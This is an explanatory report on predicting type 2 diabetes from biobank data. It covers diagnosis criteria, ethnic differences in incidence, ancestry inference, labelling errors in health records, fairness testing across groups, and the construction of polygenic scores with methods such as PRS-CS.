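# Predicting type 2 diabetes from biobank data: genetic and environmental risk models and their fairness across ancestry groups

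## Type 2 diabetes, genetic ancestry and how a risk model is tested

Type 2 diabetes is a chronic disease in which blood glucose stays too high. The body's tissues respond weakly to insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, and the beta cells of the pancreas gradually fail to make enough insulin to compensate. Age, body weight, inactivity, living conditions and inherited DNA all affect who develops the disease. Researchers combine these factors into risk models, which estimate a person's chance of developing it. They now build many of these models from biobanks, large research collections that link people's biological samples to questionnaires, measurements and health records. Most of the DNA data used in the models comes from people of European ancestry, and several of the groups in which diabetes is most common are poorly represented.

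About 589 million adults aged 20 to 79, or one in nine, had diabetes in 2024, according to the International Diabetes Federation's *Over 250 million people worldwide unaware they have diabetes* (2025). About 252 million of them did not know they had it. Type 2 accounts for more than 90% of cases. The federation projects that 853 million adults will have diabetes by 2050.

### Diagnosis and the case for early detection

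Clinicians diagnose diabetes from the glucose level. The American Diabetes Association's *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (2025) accepts three tests for people without symptoms and defines prediabetes as an intermediate range below each test's threshold for diabetes.

| Test | Prediabetes | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| HbA1c (glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average glucose over about three months) | 5.7–6.4% | 6.5% or more |
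| Plasma glucose after an eight-hour fast | 100–125 mg/dL (5.6–6.9 mmol/L) | 126 mg/dL (7.0 mmol/L) or more |
| Plasma glucose two hours after a 75 g glucose drink | 140–199 mg/dL (7.8–11.0 mmol/L) | 200 mg/dL (11.1 mmol/L) or more |

A diabetes diagnosis normally requires two abnormal results. For example, a patient with an HbA1c of 7.0% has diabetes if a repeat test gives 6.8%, or if fasting glucose is also over its threshold. A single random glucose reading of 200 mg/dL or more is enough only if the patient has classic symptoms, such as constant thirst and unexplained weight loss, or is in an emergency caused by high glucose. In borderline cases, the result can depend on which test is used. The glucose drink test identifies more people than the other two, and HbA1c is inaccurate in some people whose red blood cells turn over unusually fast.

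Risk rises smoothly across the thresholds. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* cites a review of 16 cohorts with 44,203 people, in which between 9% and 25% of those with an HbA1c of 5.5 to 6.0% developed diabetes within five years, compared with between 25% and 50% of those at 6.0 to 6.5%. A risk model therefore predicts both when someone will cross a threshold on a continuous scale and when a clinician will detect it.

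Type 2 diabetes can go unnoticed for years because it may cause no symptoms while its complications are already developing. Prasad, Hakaste and Tuomi (2025) explain in *Clinical use of polygenic scores in type 2 diabetes* that this is why researchers have produced so many calculators for early detection. Most of these compute a clinical score, which estimates risk from routine facts such as age, body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and family history. People whom a calculator flags can take a blood test, and those with prediabetes can lower their risk through diet, exercise and weight loss. In the long follow-up of the Diabetes Prevention Program, an American trial, people who did not progress from prediabetes to diabetes had lower rates of eye and kidney disease. However, prevention trials have shown a benefit mainly in people with a raised two-hour glucose. Less is known about people selected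 in other ways, which matters for genetic prediction.

### Which groups have more diabetes

In 2021–2023, 15.7% of American Indian and Alaska Native adults in the United States had diagnosed diabetes, compared with 12.2% of Black adults, 11.8% of Hispanic adults, 9.7% of Asian adults and 7.1% of White adults. The American Diabetes Association cites these figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Statistics About Diabetes*. Rates also vary widely within these groups. In 2019–2021, they ranged from 6.1% in Korean Americans to 12.2% in Filipino Americans within the Asian category, and from 5.0% in people of South American origin to 13.3% in Puerto Ricans within the Hispanic category. All these figures count only diagnosed cases. The CDC estimates in *A U.S. Report Card* (2026) that more than one in four American adults with diabetes do not know they have it, so a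 group with poor access to testing will look healthier than it is.

British data show a similar pattern. *Trends in type 2 diabetes incidence and BMI at diagnosis* (Holman, O'Keefe and colleagues, 2026) used the National Diabetes Audit, which covers nearly every general practice in England. It found more new diagnoses per head among Asian and Black adults than among White adults in every age band from 20 to 79, and the lowest BMI at diagnosis among Asian patients. The systematic review *Evidence of ethnic variations in the relationships between routinely recorded clinical factors* reported a mean age at onset of 51 to 58 years in White groups, 48 to 54 in Black groups and 44 to 46 in South Asian groups.

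Shamsutdinova, Stahl and Das-Munshi (2026), in *Inequalities in type 2 diabetes incidence in a multiethnic population*, followed 339,515 adults in South London who initially had no diabetes. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that South Asian patients developed diabetes at 3.83 times the rate of White British patients, Black African patients at 3.29 times and Black Caribbean patients at 2.92 times. The ratios fell to 3.50, 2.20 and 2.13 when the researchers also adjusted for country of birth, neighbourhood deprivation, BMI, family history, and physical and mental illness, so these recorded factors accounted for only part of the differences.

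The data cannot show whether genes explain the remainder. Shamsutdinova and colleagues worked from health records, without DNA, and the records were incomplete. BMI was missing for 31% of patients, and a family history of diabetes was recorded for only 0.3%, far too low to be the true figure. The researchers suggest that discrimination, access to care and other conditions missing from the records may contribute.

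### Variants, scores and ancestry

Prasad and colleagues cite a heritability of 69% for type 2 diabetes among Europeans aged 35 to 60, meaning that genetic differences account for about that share of the variation in susceptibility within that population. This figure cannot be used to explain why two populations differ.

A genetic variant is a place in the DNA where people differ, often by a single letter. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests millions of variants one by one to see whether each is more common in people with the disease than in people without it. Nearby variants tend to pass from parent to child together, and the resulting correlation between them is called linkage disequilibrium. A variant associated with the disease in a GWAS may therefore have no effect of its own but be correlated with a nearby variant that does. These correlations differ between populations, so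 a good marker of risk in one population can be a poor marker in another. A polygenic score, which many papers call a polygenic risk score, adds up a person's risk variants, each weighted by its estimated effect.

The diabetes rates above are grouped by race or ethnicity, whereas studies of polygenic scores usually group people by genetic ancestry. *Implications of self-identified race, ethnicity, and genetic ancestry on genetic association studies* (Johnson and Pasaniuc, 2024) defines race as a social label based on real or perceived physical features, social identity and geographic history, and ethnicity as a social label for a group with a common culture, language or traditions. Genetic ancestry concerns the populations from which a person's recent biological ancestors came, and the DNA inherited from them. The three categories overlap because history shaped them all, but they are not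 interchangeable. Researchers still confuse them. In one survey that Johnson and Pasaniuc cite, 49% of studies used "ancestry" for data that were not genetic.

Biobanks seldom have records of their participants' ancestors, so analysts infer ancestry from DNA. They reduce each person's genotypes to a few numbers, called principal components, that capture the main patterns of genetic variation in the sample. On a graph of these numbers, participants form a continuous spread that roughly follows geography. The analysts add reference samples of known origin, often from the public 1000 Genomes Project, and an algorithm assigns each participant to the nearest cluster of reference samples. A genetic ancestry group is therefore a set of people whose DNA resembles the same reference samples.

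The borders of such a group depend on the method, the choice of references and who else is in the dataset. Analyses often exclude participants who fall between clusters. Birney, Inouye and colleagues (2021) argue in *The language of race, ethnicity, and ancestry in human genetic research* that human genetic diversity does not divide naturally into categories at a global scale. They still consider grouping necessary in genetic research because diet, income and stress vary with ancestry, and researchers who run a GWAS on everyone at once could mistake the effects of these factors for those of a variant. Comparing people of similar ancestry reduces that risk and keeps the statistics simple.

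The largest recent effort on diabetes scores shows how rough ancestry groupings can be. *Multi-ancestry polygenic risk scores for the prediction of type 2 diabetes* (Huerta-Chagoya, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined data from more than two million people in five groups: African or African American, Admixed American, East Asian, European and South Asian. It assigned some cohorts to groups by genetic similarity to reference samples and others by country of origin. People in the "Admixed American" group have very different proportions of Indigenous American, European and African ancestry, so an accuracy figure for the group is an average that may not hold for any one member.

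### How researchers test a model

The cases used to test a risk model can be prevalent, meaning people who already have diabetes when they join a study, or incident, meaning people who develop it, or at least are diagnosed, afterwards. The distinction matters little for inherited DNA, which does not change when someone falls ill, but it matters a great deal for diet, weight and HbA1c, which patients and doctors start trying to change once they learn of the disease. A model that used these measurements from prevalent cases would partly be detecting the treatment. Shamsutdinova and colleagues therefore removed everyone with a diabetes code, a relevant prescription or a high glucose reading before counting new cases. Even so, 58% of their patients had no HbA1c on record, so some "new" cases must have been old ones that nobody had tested.

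The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The C-index extends this to time to diagnosis. Among pairs of people in which one is known to have developed diabetes before the other, it is the share in which the model gave the earlier case the higher risk. In one large analysis that Prasad and colleagues review, a polygenic score had a C-index of 0.716 for diabetes within ten years, compared with 0.780 for BMI and 0.826 for HbA1c, a blood test. Although HbA1c ranked people more accurately, a polygenic score is available decades earlier.

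Both measures depend on who takes part. Diabetes is more common in older people, so a model tested on people aged 20 to 80 can reach a fairly high AUC from age alone, and the same model will do worse among people of similar age. For this reason, Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues report the incremental AUC, which is the AUC of a model with the polygenic score, age, sex and principal components minus the AUC of the same model without the score.

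Studies also report a score's strength as an odds ratio per standard deviation (SD). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the odds ratio per SD is the factor by which they rise for each SD of the score. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues found a ratio of 2.36 for their multi-ancestry score in people of European ancestry. Someone two SDs above the average would then have about 5.6 times the odds of someone at the average (2.36 × 2.36). But an odds ratio of 2.36 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.73 for the score alone, if the score follows bell curves of equal width in cases and non-cases. Under that assumption, the AUC is Φ(ln OR / √2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

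An odds ratio also doesn't give a person's actual risk, which depends on the base rate, or how common the disease is in a group before any prediction is made. If people with an average score have a 5% risk, those scoring one standard deviation higher have an 11% risk. With the same odds ratio, the risk would rise from 15% to 29% in a group where the disease is more common.

Whether the predicted risks are right in this absolute sense is a matter of calibration, the agreement between predicted risk and the share of people who develop the disease. A model can do well on ranking and badly on this. Suppose it sorts 300 people into three bands of 100:

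| Band | Predicted ten-year risk | Predicted cases | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 | 5 |
| Middle | 30% | 30 | 15 |
| High | 60% | 60 | 30 |

The model ranks the bands correctly, and comparing each of the 50 cases with each of the 250 non-cases gives an AUC of 0.70. But each person's predicted risk is twice their real risk. A prevention programme that admits anyone with a predicted risk above 25% would take 200 people, although only the 100 in the high band have a real risk above 25%. Halving the predictions would fix this without changing the AUC, but researchers would know to halve them only after following people from that population and counting the cases.

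Errors of this kind are likely when a model fitted to one group is used on another with a different base rate, and they can go in the other direction. In South London, South Asian patients still had 3.5 times the rate of White British patients after the full adjustment. A model fitted to White British patients using only the factors in that adjustment would estimate a South Asian patient's risk at less than a third of its real level, even if it ranked South Asian patients well relative to one another. QDiabetes, a clinical calculator developed in Britain, includes ethnicity as an input, which raises its own questions of fairness.

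Ranking is also a problem for the genetic part of a model when researchers build it mostly on one population and doctors apply it to another, because its weights reflect the linkage disequilibrium and variant frequencies of the people in the GWAS. Huerta-Chagoya and colleagues estimate that more than 70% of the data behind existing type 2 diabetes scores came from populations of mainly European ancestry.

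## Who is in the biobanks and how diabetes is recorded

The imbalance in the data starts with recruitment. Johnson and Pasaniuc distinguish population biobanks, which sample the residents of a country or region, from biobanks inside health systems, which link patients' DNA to their routine care records. Patients of one health system receive care under similar procedures, so their records are easier to compare, but they tend to be sicker than average. Nine collections supply much of the data for diabetes prediction or help fill the largest gaps in that data.

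| Biobank | Participants | Who joined | Ancestry or ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | About 500,000 | People aged 40–69 who answered a postal invitation, 2006–2010 | About 95% White |
| All of Us (United States) | 888,000 enrolled | Adults who sign up online or through a health care provider | 59% White, 20% Hispanic, 19% Black, 3% Asian |
| Million Veteran Program (United States) | Over 1 million | Military veterans, about nine in ten of them men | About 71% European, 19% African, 9% Admixed American |
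| FinnGen (Finland) | About 500,000 | Hospital patients, blood donors and members of older studies | Almost all Finnish |
| BioBank Japan | About 270,000 | Hospital patients with at least one of a list of common diseases | Japanese |
| China Kadoorie Biobank | About 510,000 | Adults in five urban and five rural areas, 2004–2008 | Chinese |
| Genes & Health (England) | 48,144 in 2022 | British Pakistanis and Bangladeshis aged 16 and over | South Asian |
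| Mexico City Prospective Study | About 150,000 | Adults aged 35 and over in two districts, visited at home, 1998–2004 | Mostly mixed Indigenous American and European |
| AWI-Gen (Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, South Africa) | About 12,000 | Adults, mostly aged 40–60, at six research sites | African |

Even a very large biobank can include few people from a given group. UK Biobank has about 8,000 Black participants, enough for hundreds of new diabetes cases but not thousands. Most people of African ancestry in the larger collections are African Americans, whose African ancestors came mainly from western Africa. AWI-Gen includes people from eastern and southern Africa, but it is about one-fortieth the size of UK Biobank.

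Genes & Health recruits mainly in community settings and general practices. Hodgson, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating polygenic risk scores in the prediction of type 2 diabetes risk*, used its records to identify 7,599 people with type 2 diabetes, whose mean age at diagnosis was 46. More than half of them (52.8%) lived in the most deprived fifth of UK neighbourhoods. Few genetic studies reach people in such deprived areas, whatever their ancestry.

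### All of Us and its budget

All of Us, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), set out to enrol a million people, with an emphasis on groups that medical research had neglected. Its June 2026 release covers more than 747,000 participants, with 535,000 whole genomes and nearly 482,000 health records, according to NIH (2026). More than a third of participants therefore have no health record in the dataset. NIH describes 86% of participants as coming from underrepresented communities, but that figure does not measure ancestry because it also counts women, older adults, people with disabilities and rural residents.

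The All of Us percentages in the table come from *Ancestry-attenuated effects of socioeconomic deprivation on type 2 diabetes disparities* (Lam, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 86,488 participants from the four largest racial and ethnic groups in an earlier release. That release did not identify American Indian and Alaska Native participants, whose group has the highest rate of diagnosed diabetes in the United States.

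The programme is now shrinking. It received $541 million in fiscal year 2023, but its budget had fallen by 72% by 2026 as a ten-year fund created by Congress ran down. This account comes from Friends of All of Us Research Program's *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026), a letter in which universities, medical societies and other supporters ask Congress for more money. NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships* projects $122 million for fiscal year 2027, nearly 80% below the 2023 level. Other NIH institutes and two federal agencies added about $106 million in 2026 for studies that use the programme. NIH acknowledges that the cuts have reduced enrolment and data collection and delayed a children's cohort. Existing data remain available, but the programme will add fewer people from the groups that other biobanks lack.

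### What volunteering does to estimated risks

UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people, and about 5.5% joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants With Those of the General Population* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that these volunteers lived in less deprived areas than other people their age and were less likely to smoke or be obese. Among volunteers aged 70 to 74, the death rate was 46% lower for men and 56% lower for women than in the general population. A model that takes its base rate from such volunteers will tend to underestimate risk in the general population.

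All of Us, by contrast, overrepresents people with diabetes, probably because many participants joined through a clinic. After adjusting for age and sex, Lam and colleagues found type 2 diabetes in 21.9% of Black, 19.9% of Hispanic, 15.1% of Asian and 14.8% of White participants. Each group's rate is at least 1.5 times the CDC's national rate of diagnosed diabetes, though the comparison is rough because the two calculations treat age differently. BioBank Japan is a more extreme case because it recruited patients who had particular diseases, including type 2 diabetes. The share of its participants with diabetes therefore can't be used to estimate how common diabetes is in Japan.

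A wrong base rate is fairly easy to correct if good national statistics exist. Selection can also distort the relationship between a risk factor and the disease, which is harder to detect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 poor people and 100 of 1,000 rich people have diabetes. A biobank recruits 30% of the rich people with diabetes, because they attend the clinics where it recruits, and 10% of everyone else. It then has 100 poor participants, 20 of them with diabetes, and 120 rich participants, 30 of them with diabetes. Diabetes is twice as common among the poor in the population, but in the biobank it is more common among the rich, at 25% compared with 20%.

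Such recruitment could produce the pattern that Lam and colleagues found. Deprivation was associated with more diabetes across their whole sample, but with less diabetes within the Black and Hispanic groups. They call this result paradoxical and suggest that the nature of the All of Us data, access to health care, diet and lifestyle may explain it. Missed diagnoses among people with little access to care are another plausible cause.

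Selective volunteering can also bias polygenic scores, because body weight and illness affect whether people volunteer, and both are partly inherited. If people with diabetes tend not to volunteer, the volunteers with high genetic risk will disproportionately be people who have not developed it, and the score will appear to predict diabetes less well than it does. To correct for this, analysts can give more weight to participants who resemble the people who did not volunteer. This works only for characteristics that both the biobank and a national survey measured, and it cannot make up for missing data on groups with almost no participants.

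### From health records to a diabetes label

To train or test a model, researchers must label each participant as a case or a non-case. They rarely have a doctor examine everyone, so they base the labels on several kinds of evidence, as in UK Biobank.

The first evidence of diabetes is self-report at recruitment, when participants said whether a doctor had ever told them they had diabetes and, if so, at what age. These answers depend on memory and miss undiagnosed diabetes, and people often do not know which type they have. Researchers therefore look for signs of type 1 diabetes, such as a young age at diagnosis and immediate treatment with insulin, and exclude women who had diabetes only in pregnancy.

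A prescription for a glucose-lowering drug supports a self-reported diagnosis and can reveal one that the participant forgot to mention. A prescription alone is weaker evidence, because doctors also prescribe metformin, the most common diabetes drug, for polycystic ovary syndrome.

Hospital codes add people whose diabetes was recorded during an admission, often for another illness. They also let researchers follow participants after recruitment without contacting them. But general practitioners (GPs) diagnose and treat most patients with type 2 diabetes. Someone who takes metformin for ten years without a hospital admission therefore looks like a non-case, and someone first admitted in the eighth year of treatment seems to have developed diabetes that year.

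GP codes would fill most of this gap. According to UK Biobank, they capture milder disease than hospital records do, and at an earlier stage. However, the general research release covers only about 230,000 participants (45%), and their GP records stop in 2016 or 2017. England had no central system for sharing GP data with researchers, unlike Scotland and Wales.

Of these sources, only laboratory values can reveal undiagnosed diabetes. UK Biobank measured HbA1c in blood taken at recruitment, so researchers can find participants who reported no diabetes but had a level of 6.5% or higher. It also measured glucose, but participants had not fasted, so the fasting threshold does not apply. Most participants have no later sample, so these measurements identify undiagnosed diabetes only at the start of the study.

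The evidence is therefore much better for prevalent cases than for incident ones. *Integrated clinical risk prediction of type 2 diabetes* (Ritchie, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) identified prevalent cases in UK Biobank from self-report, prescriptions and earlier hospital records, but incident cases from hospital records alone. Its test set of 245,117 people of European ancestry included 11,080 prevalent cases and 6,016 incident cases over ten years. The paper analysed the two groups of cases separately because the methods of identifying them differed so much.

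These choices can change how strong a score appears, even within one ancestry group. Among people of European ancestry, Ritchie and colleagues' polygenic score had an odds ratio per SD of 2.30 for prevalent diabetes in UK Biobank and 1.92 in All of Us. For incident diabetes, the corresponding hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which people develop the disease, was 1.80 in UK Biobank and 2.07 in INTERVAL, a study of English blood donors. The cohorts differ in age, health and records, so the definition of diabetes may explain only part of these differences. If two ancestry groups came from different biobanks, a similar difference between them could easily be mistaken for a genetic one.

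UK Biobank's records should improve. On 10 February 2026 the British government published a legal notice allowing NHS England to share coded GP data for all participants in England. The data will include diagnoses, prescriptions, referrals and test results, but not doctors' notes or letters. UK Biobank (2026) expects the number of recorded cases of some conditions to double. When this was announced, it still needed a data-sharing agreement and an automated system to stop researchers from taking the data off its platform.

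Other biobanks use different records. FinnGen uses national registers that include drug purchases, so it can detect treated diabetes in people who never enter hospital. Genes & Health combines GP and hospital codes. The Mexico City study measured HbA1c at recruitment but has followed participants mainly through death records, so it is far more useful for studying existing diabetes than for predicting new cases.

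In All of Us, Lam and colleagues grouped diagnosis codes into a standard research category for type 2 diabetes. They excluded people whose other codes indicated similar conditions, because they could not be confident that these people were non-cases. This reduces labeling errors, but it also removes some of the people who are hardest to classify. A model may therefore be more accurate in this sample than in a clinic, where borderline patients cannot be left out.

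Choosing among definitions is far from a technicality. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity*, applied three definitions to medical records from a network based in Florida:

| Definition | Patients who met it |
|---|---|
| A type 2 diabetes code at two outpatient visits within 18 months, or at one hospital stay | 24,043 |
| A code and a diabetes prescription within 90 days | 12,458 |
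| A code and an HbA1c of 6.5% or more within 90 days | 4,092 |

Of the 34,130 patients who met at least one definition, only 802 met all three. Many of the others presumably had diabetes too, but the records available to the network did not include a test or prescription at the right time.

### Errors that differ between groups

The largest error is usually undiagnosed disease. China Kadoorie Biobank could measure it because staff tested participants' glucose at recruitment. Bragg, Holmes and colleagues (2017), in *Association Between Diabetes and Cause-Specific Mortality in Rural and Urban Areas of China*, reported that 5.9% of participants had diabetes, including 3.1% who already had a diagnosis and 2.8% whose diabetes was found by screening. A biobank that relied on existing diagnoses would have missed nearly half the cases.

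Testing is also uneven in countries with better access to care. Hodgson and colleagues wanted to calculate QDiabetes, the British clinical score, for 13,648 members of Genes & Health who had no diabetes in May 2010. Only 4,334 had the fasting glucose result that one version requires, and 864 had the HbA1c result required for another. Doctors are more likely to test patients they suspect of having diabetes. They may also test South Asian patients more where they know these patients are at high risk, which would leave fewer cases undiagnosed. Poor access to care leaves more cases undiagnosed, so researchers have to measure the size and direction of the error for each group.

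Gaps in care records cause further errors. An American patient may visit several unconnected providers, and a biobank may receive records from only one. Huang and colleagues measured these gaps by comparing each patient's medical records with their insurance claims. They averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of inpatient visits that appeared in the medical records, and classed an average of at least 20% as high continuity.

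The model trained on high-continuity patients had an AUC of 0.901 on similar patients but only 0.569 on low-continuity ones, little better than guessing. The model trained on low-continuity patients had an AUC of 0.795 on similar patients and 0.600 on high-continuity ones. A model trained on both groups did reasonably well on each, with AUCs of 0.860 and 0.788. Researchers often keep only patients with complete records to get cleaner labels, and these results suggest that such models may fail on patients with less complete records.

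Minority patients sometimes have better records than White patients. Among patients who met the code-based definition, 39% of Hispanic and 35% of Black patients had high continuity, compared with 20% of White patients. Huang and colleagues suspect that this is because their data include claims from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Nearly half of the Hispanic patients on Medicaid had high continuity, compared with 13% of those on Medicare, the programme mainly for older people.

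Some genetic variants make HbA1c a less accurate measure of blood glucose. Glucose attaches to haemoglobin throughout the life of a red blood cell, so a variant that shortens the cell's life or alters its haemoglobin can lower the reading without lowering glucose. Two such variants are much more common in people with African ancestry because they protect against malaria. In *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes*, the American Diabetes Association reports that African Americans with sickle cell trait, meaning one copy of the sickle cell variant, have an HbA1c about 0.3 percentage points lower than non-carriers with the same average glucose. The G202A variant of the *G6PD* gene, which about 11% of African Americans carry, lowers HbA1c by about 0.8 points in men with the variant and 0.7 points in women with two copies.

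These differences are large enough to change a diagnosis. A man whose HbA1c would otherwise be 7.0%, in the diabetic range, would have a reading of about 6.2% with the *G6PD* variant and appear to have prediabetes. Men have only one X chromosome, where *G6PD* is located, so a single copy of the variant is enough to affect them.

The average difference between Black and White Americans is in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues cite research in which the best HbA1c threshold for detecting diabetes was higher in Black patients than in White patients, so the usual threshold could lead to some Black patients being wrongly diagnosed. HbA1c may therefore miss diabetes in carriers of these variants and overdiagnose it in other Black patients. Correcting for race by raising the threshold for all Black patients would make the error worse for carriers.

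### How a fairness test can mislead

A fairness test compares a model's accuracy across groups, but it normally measures that accuracy against recorded diabetes rather than true diabetes. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed 180 of them in group A and 140 in group B, with no false diagnoses. In both groups, the model has an AUC of 0.80 for true diabetes and, at the chosen threshold, flags 70% of the people who have it and 25% of those who don't.

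| | True value in both groups | Measured in group A | Measured in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with diabetes | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Non-cases wrongly flagged | 25% | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.793 | 0.779 |

The test shows a small gap in errors between the groups that isn't real, because some of the people counted as wrongly flagged have undiagnosed diabetes, and group B has more of them. The effect on calibration is much larger. A model that correctly predicts an average risk of 20% in both groups appears to overestimate risk by 11% in group A and 43% in group B. If analysts respond by lowering its average predictions to 18% in group A and 14% in group B, the model will appear well calibrated in both groups but will underestimate risk in group B by nearly a third.

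The AUC figures follow from a simple formula:

measured AUC = 0.5 + (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Here PPV is the share of recorded cases who really have diabetes, and NPV is the share of recorded non-cases who do not. In group B, PPV is 1 and NPV is 800/860, or 0.93. False diagnoses lower the measured AUC more than missed ones in this example. If 20 healthy people in group B also had a diabetes code, PPV would fall to 0.875 and the measured AUC to 0.74, although the model's ranking of true cases would not change.

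In the Florida data, the group wrongly flagged more often differed with the definition of diabetes. With the code-based definition, the model trained and tested on all patients wrongly flagged 18.6% of Black non-cases and 7.3% of White ones. With the definition based on HbA1c, a separate model wrongly flagged 1.1% and 5.9%. Huang and colleagues write that errors were consistently higher for Black and Hispanic patients, but their results do not show this for every definition. Each definition also had its own matched non-cases, so relabelling alone may not explain the reversal. The paper is a draft with its study dates still blank, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

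Statistical methods can correct for some of these errors. *A Semiparametric Approach for Robust and Efficient Learning with Biobank Data* (Liu, Wang and Hong, 2024) treats true diabetes status as unobserved and estimates it by combining several imperfect signs, such as counts of billing codes and laboratory results. For a small sample of patients, experts read the medical records and classify each patient as a case, a possible case or a non-case. The method allows for mistakes by the experts too, and estimates how a genetic score relates to the underlying disease.

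It depends on the assumption that, among people with the same true disease status, errors in the records are unrelated to the genetic markers in the model. The AUC formula above needs the same assumption about any score it is applied to. Sickle cell trait and the *G6PD* variant violate it if the model includes them, because they change HbA1c directly. The problem is worse when HbA1c is both a predictor and part of the label. A carrier with diabetes may then receive a low predicted risk and a non-case label, so the model's mistake counts as a correct prediction. Measuring fasting or two-hour glucose in a random sample of each group would expose such mistakes, since neither test depends on haemoglobin.

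## How a polygenic score is built

Once researchers have labelled the cases and non-cases, they can estimate the variants' effects and calculate each person's polygenic score, S:

S = Σ (effect × number of risk alleles)

A risk allele is the version of a variant that is more common in people with the disease. Everyone has zero, one or two copies of each risk allele. Its effect is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio for one copy, so that effects can be added instead of multiplied. The formula assumes that a second copy adds as much as the first and that variants do not change each other's effects. Early studies found little or no sign of such interactions (Udler, McCarthy and colleagues, 2019, *Genetic Risk Scores for Diabetes Diagnosis and Precision Medicine*).

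An illustrative score with three variants shows the arithmetic.

| Variant | Odds ratio per copy | Effect (log-odds) | Frequency of risk allele | Copies this person carries | This person's total | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.186 |
| B | 1.11 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| C | 1.08 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Score | | | | | 0.72 | 0.346 |

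The average contribution of a variant is 2 × frequency × effect. If people inherit the variants independently, the variance of the score is the sum of 2 × frequency × (1 − frequency) × effect². Here the variance is 0.048, so the standard deviation is about 0.22. This person is therefore 1.7 standard deviations above the mean and has about 1.45 times the odds of someone with an average score. Roughly 7% of the population would score at least as high.

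The ranking depends on the comparison population. If the risk allele of variant A had a frequency of 0.5, the mean score would be 0.47 and the same person would be only 1.1 SDs above it.

A score built from these three variants predicts diabetes poorly. Its SD of 0.22 corresponds to an odds ratio per SD of 1.25 and an AUC of about 0.56. Variant A is already about as strong as any common diabetes variant, since the strongest raise risk by no more than 40% per copy, according to Udler and colleagues. A useful score therefore needs many more variants, most of them weaker than B and C.

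### Association study and quality control

The variant effects in a polygenic score come from a genome-wide association study (GWAS). For each variant, analysts regress diabetes status on the number of risk alleles a person carries, usually adjusting for age, sex and principal components. The summary statistics list each variant's estimated effect and p-value but contain no individual genetic data, so research groups can share them and pool dozens of studies. By convention, a variant is significant if its p-value is below 5 × 10⁻⁸. This threshold is the usual 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests among common variants in European genomes.

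Researchers also need clean genetic data from the people they want to score. Most biobanks use arrays that read only hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. Software then fills in millions more by comparing each person with fully sequenced genomes, a step called imputation. Brīvība, Atava and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Type 2 Diabetes Polygenic Risk Scores*, started with 3,990 people from Latvia's national genome database and 28.2 million imputed variants. They removed 206 outliers on the principal components, 24 close relatives, and 42 people whose two copies of the genome differed by an abnormal amount, which can indicate a contaminated sample. They also removed 18.4 million variants with a frequency below 1% and about 2 million with more than two versions, which left 3,718 people and 7.8 million variants.

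These routine steps affect which people and variants a score can represent. Outliers made up 5% of the Latvian sample, and people with unusual ancestry are the most likely to be outliers. The frequency filter removed about two-thirds of all variants.

### Dealing with correlated variants

The GWAS estimates cannot go directly into the formula because of linkage disequilibrium. Suppose a variant has an effect of 0.10, on a scale that gives all variants the same variance, and a neighbour correlated 0.9 with it has no effect. The GWAS will give estimates of about 0.10 for the first and 0.09 for the neighbour, so adding both would count one effect almost twice.

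The simplest way to handle correlated variants is clumping and thresholding. Within each stretch of DNA, software keeps the variant with the smallest p-value and deletes neighbours too closely correlated with it. It then deletes every remaining variant whose p-value is above a chosen limit. The method is fast and easy to understand, but it discards neighbours that have effects of their own.

Other methods keep all the variants and estimate their effects jointly. If two variants have a correlation of 0.9 and estimated effects of 0.10 and 0.09, the joint solution is 0.10 and 0, because the first variant's effect and the correlation fully explain the second estimate. The correlations come from a linkage disequilibrium panel, a set of reference genomes, because the summary statistics do not include them. The panel should resemble the GWAS population. If the correlation in the panel were 0.5,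 the same estimates would give joint effects of about 0.073 and 0.053, and the second variant would get a substantial weight even though it has no effect.

The joint methods must also deal with noise, since most of a million estimated effects are close to zero and largely due to chance. Ge, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic prediction via Bayesian regression and continuous shrinkage priors*, introduced PRS-CS, now one of the most widely used methods. It is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the data with a prior, an assumption about how large effects tend to be. For variant j the prior is

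βⱼ ~ N(0, (σ²/N) × φ × ψⱼ)

This is a bell curve centred on zero. N is the size of the GWAS, σ² is the variation in the trait that the variants leave unexplained, φ is a global parameter shared by all variants, and ψⱼ is specific to one variant. The ψ values have their own distribution, which gives the overall prior a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. This shape reflects the assumption that most effects are tiny but a few can be large. An older method, LDpred, assumes that a fraction of variants have effects and that the rest have exactly zero effect. The computer must then search through combinations of included and excluded variants, which makes it harder to adjust accurately for correlations between them.

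For a variant uncorrelated with any other, PRS-CS gives the following weight:

weight = GWAS estimate × φψ / (1 + φψ)

The weight of a variant that is uncorrelated with the others is about 1% of its estimated effect if φψ is 0.01, and half if φψ is 1. Ge and colleagues cap φψ at 1 to keep the calculation stable, so the weight of such a variant is never more than half its estimated effect. This does little harm, because halving every weight would not change how the score ranks people. The score improves because shrinkage reduces the weights of noisy variants more than those of well-supported ones. For correlated variants, the weights are (D + T⁻¹)⁻¹ times the GWAS estimates, where D is the table of correlations from the panel and T holds the φψ values.

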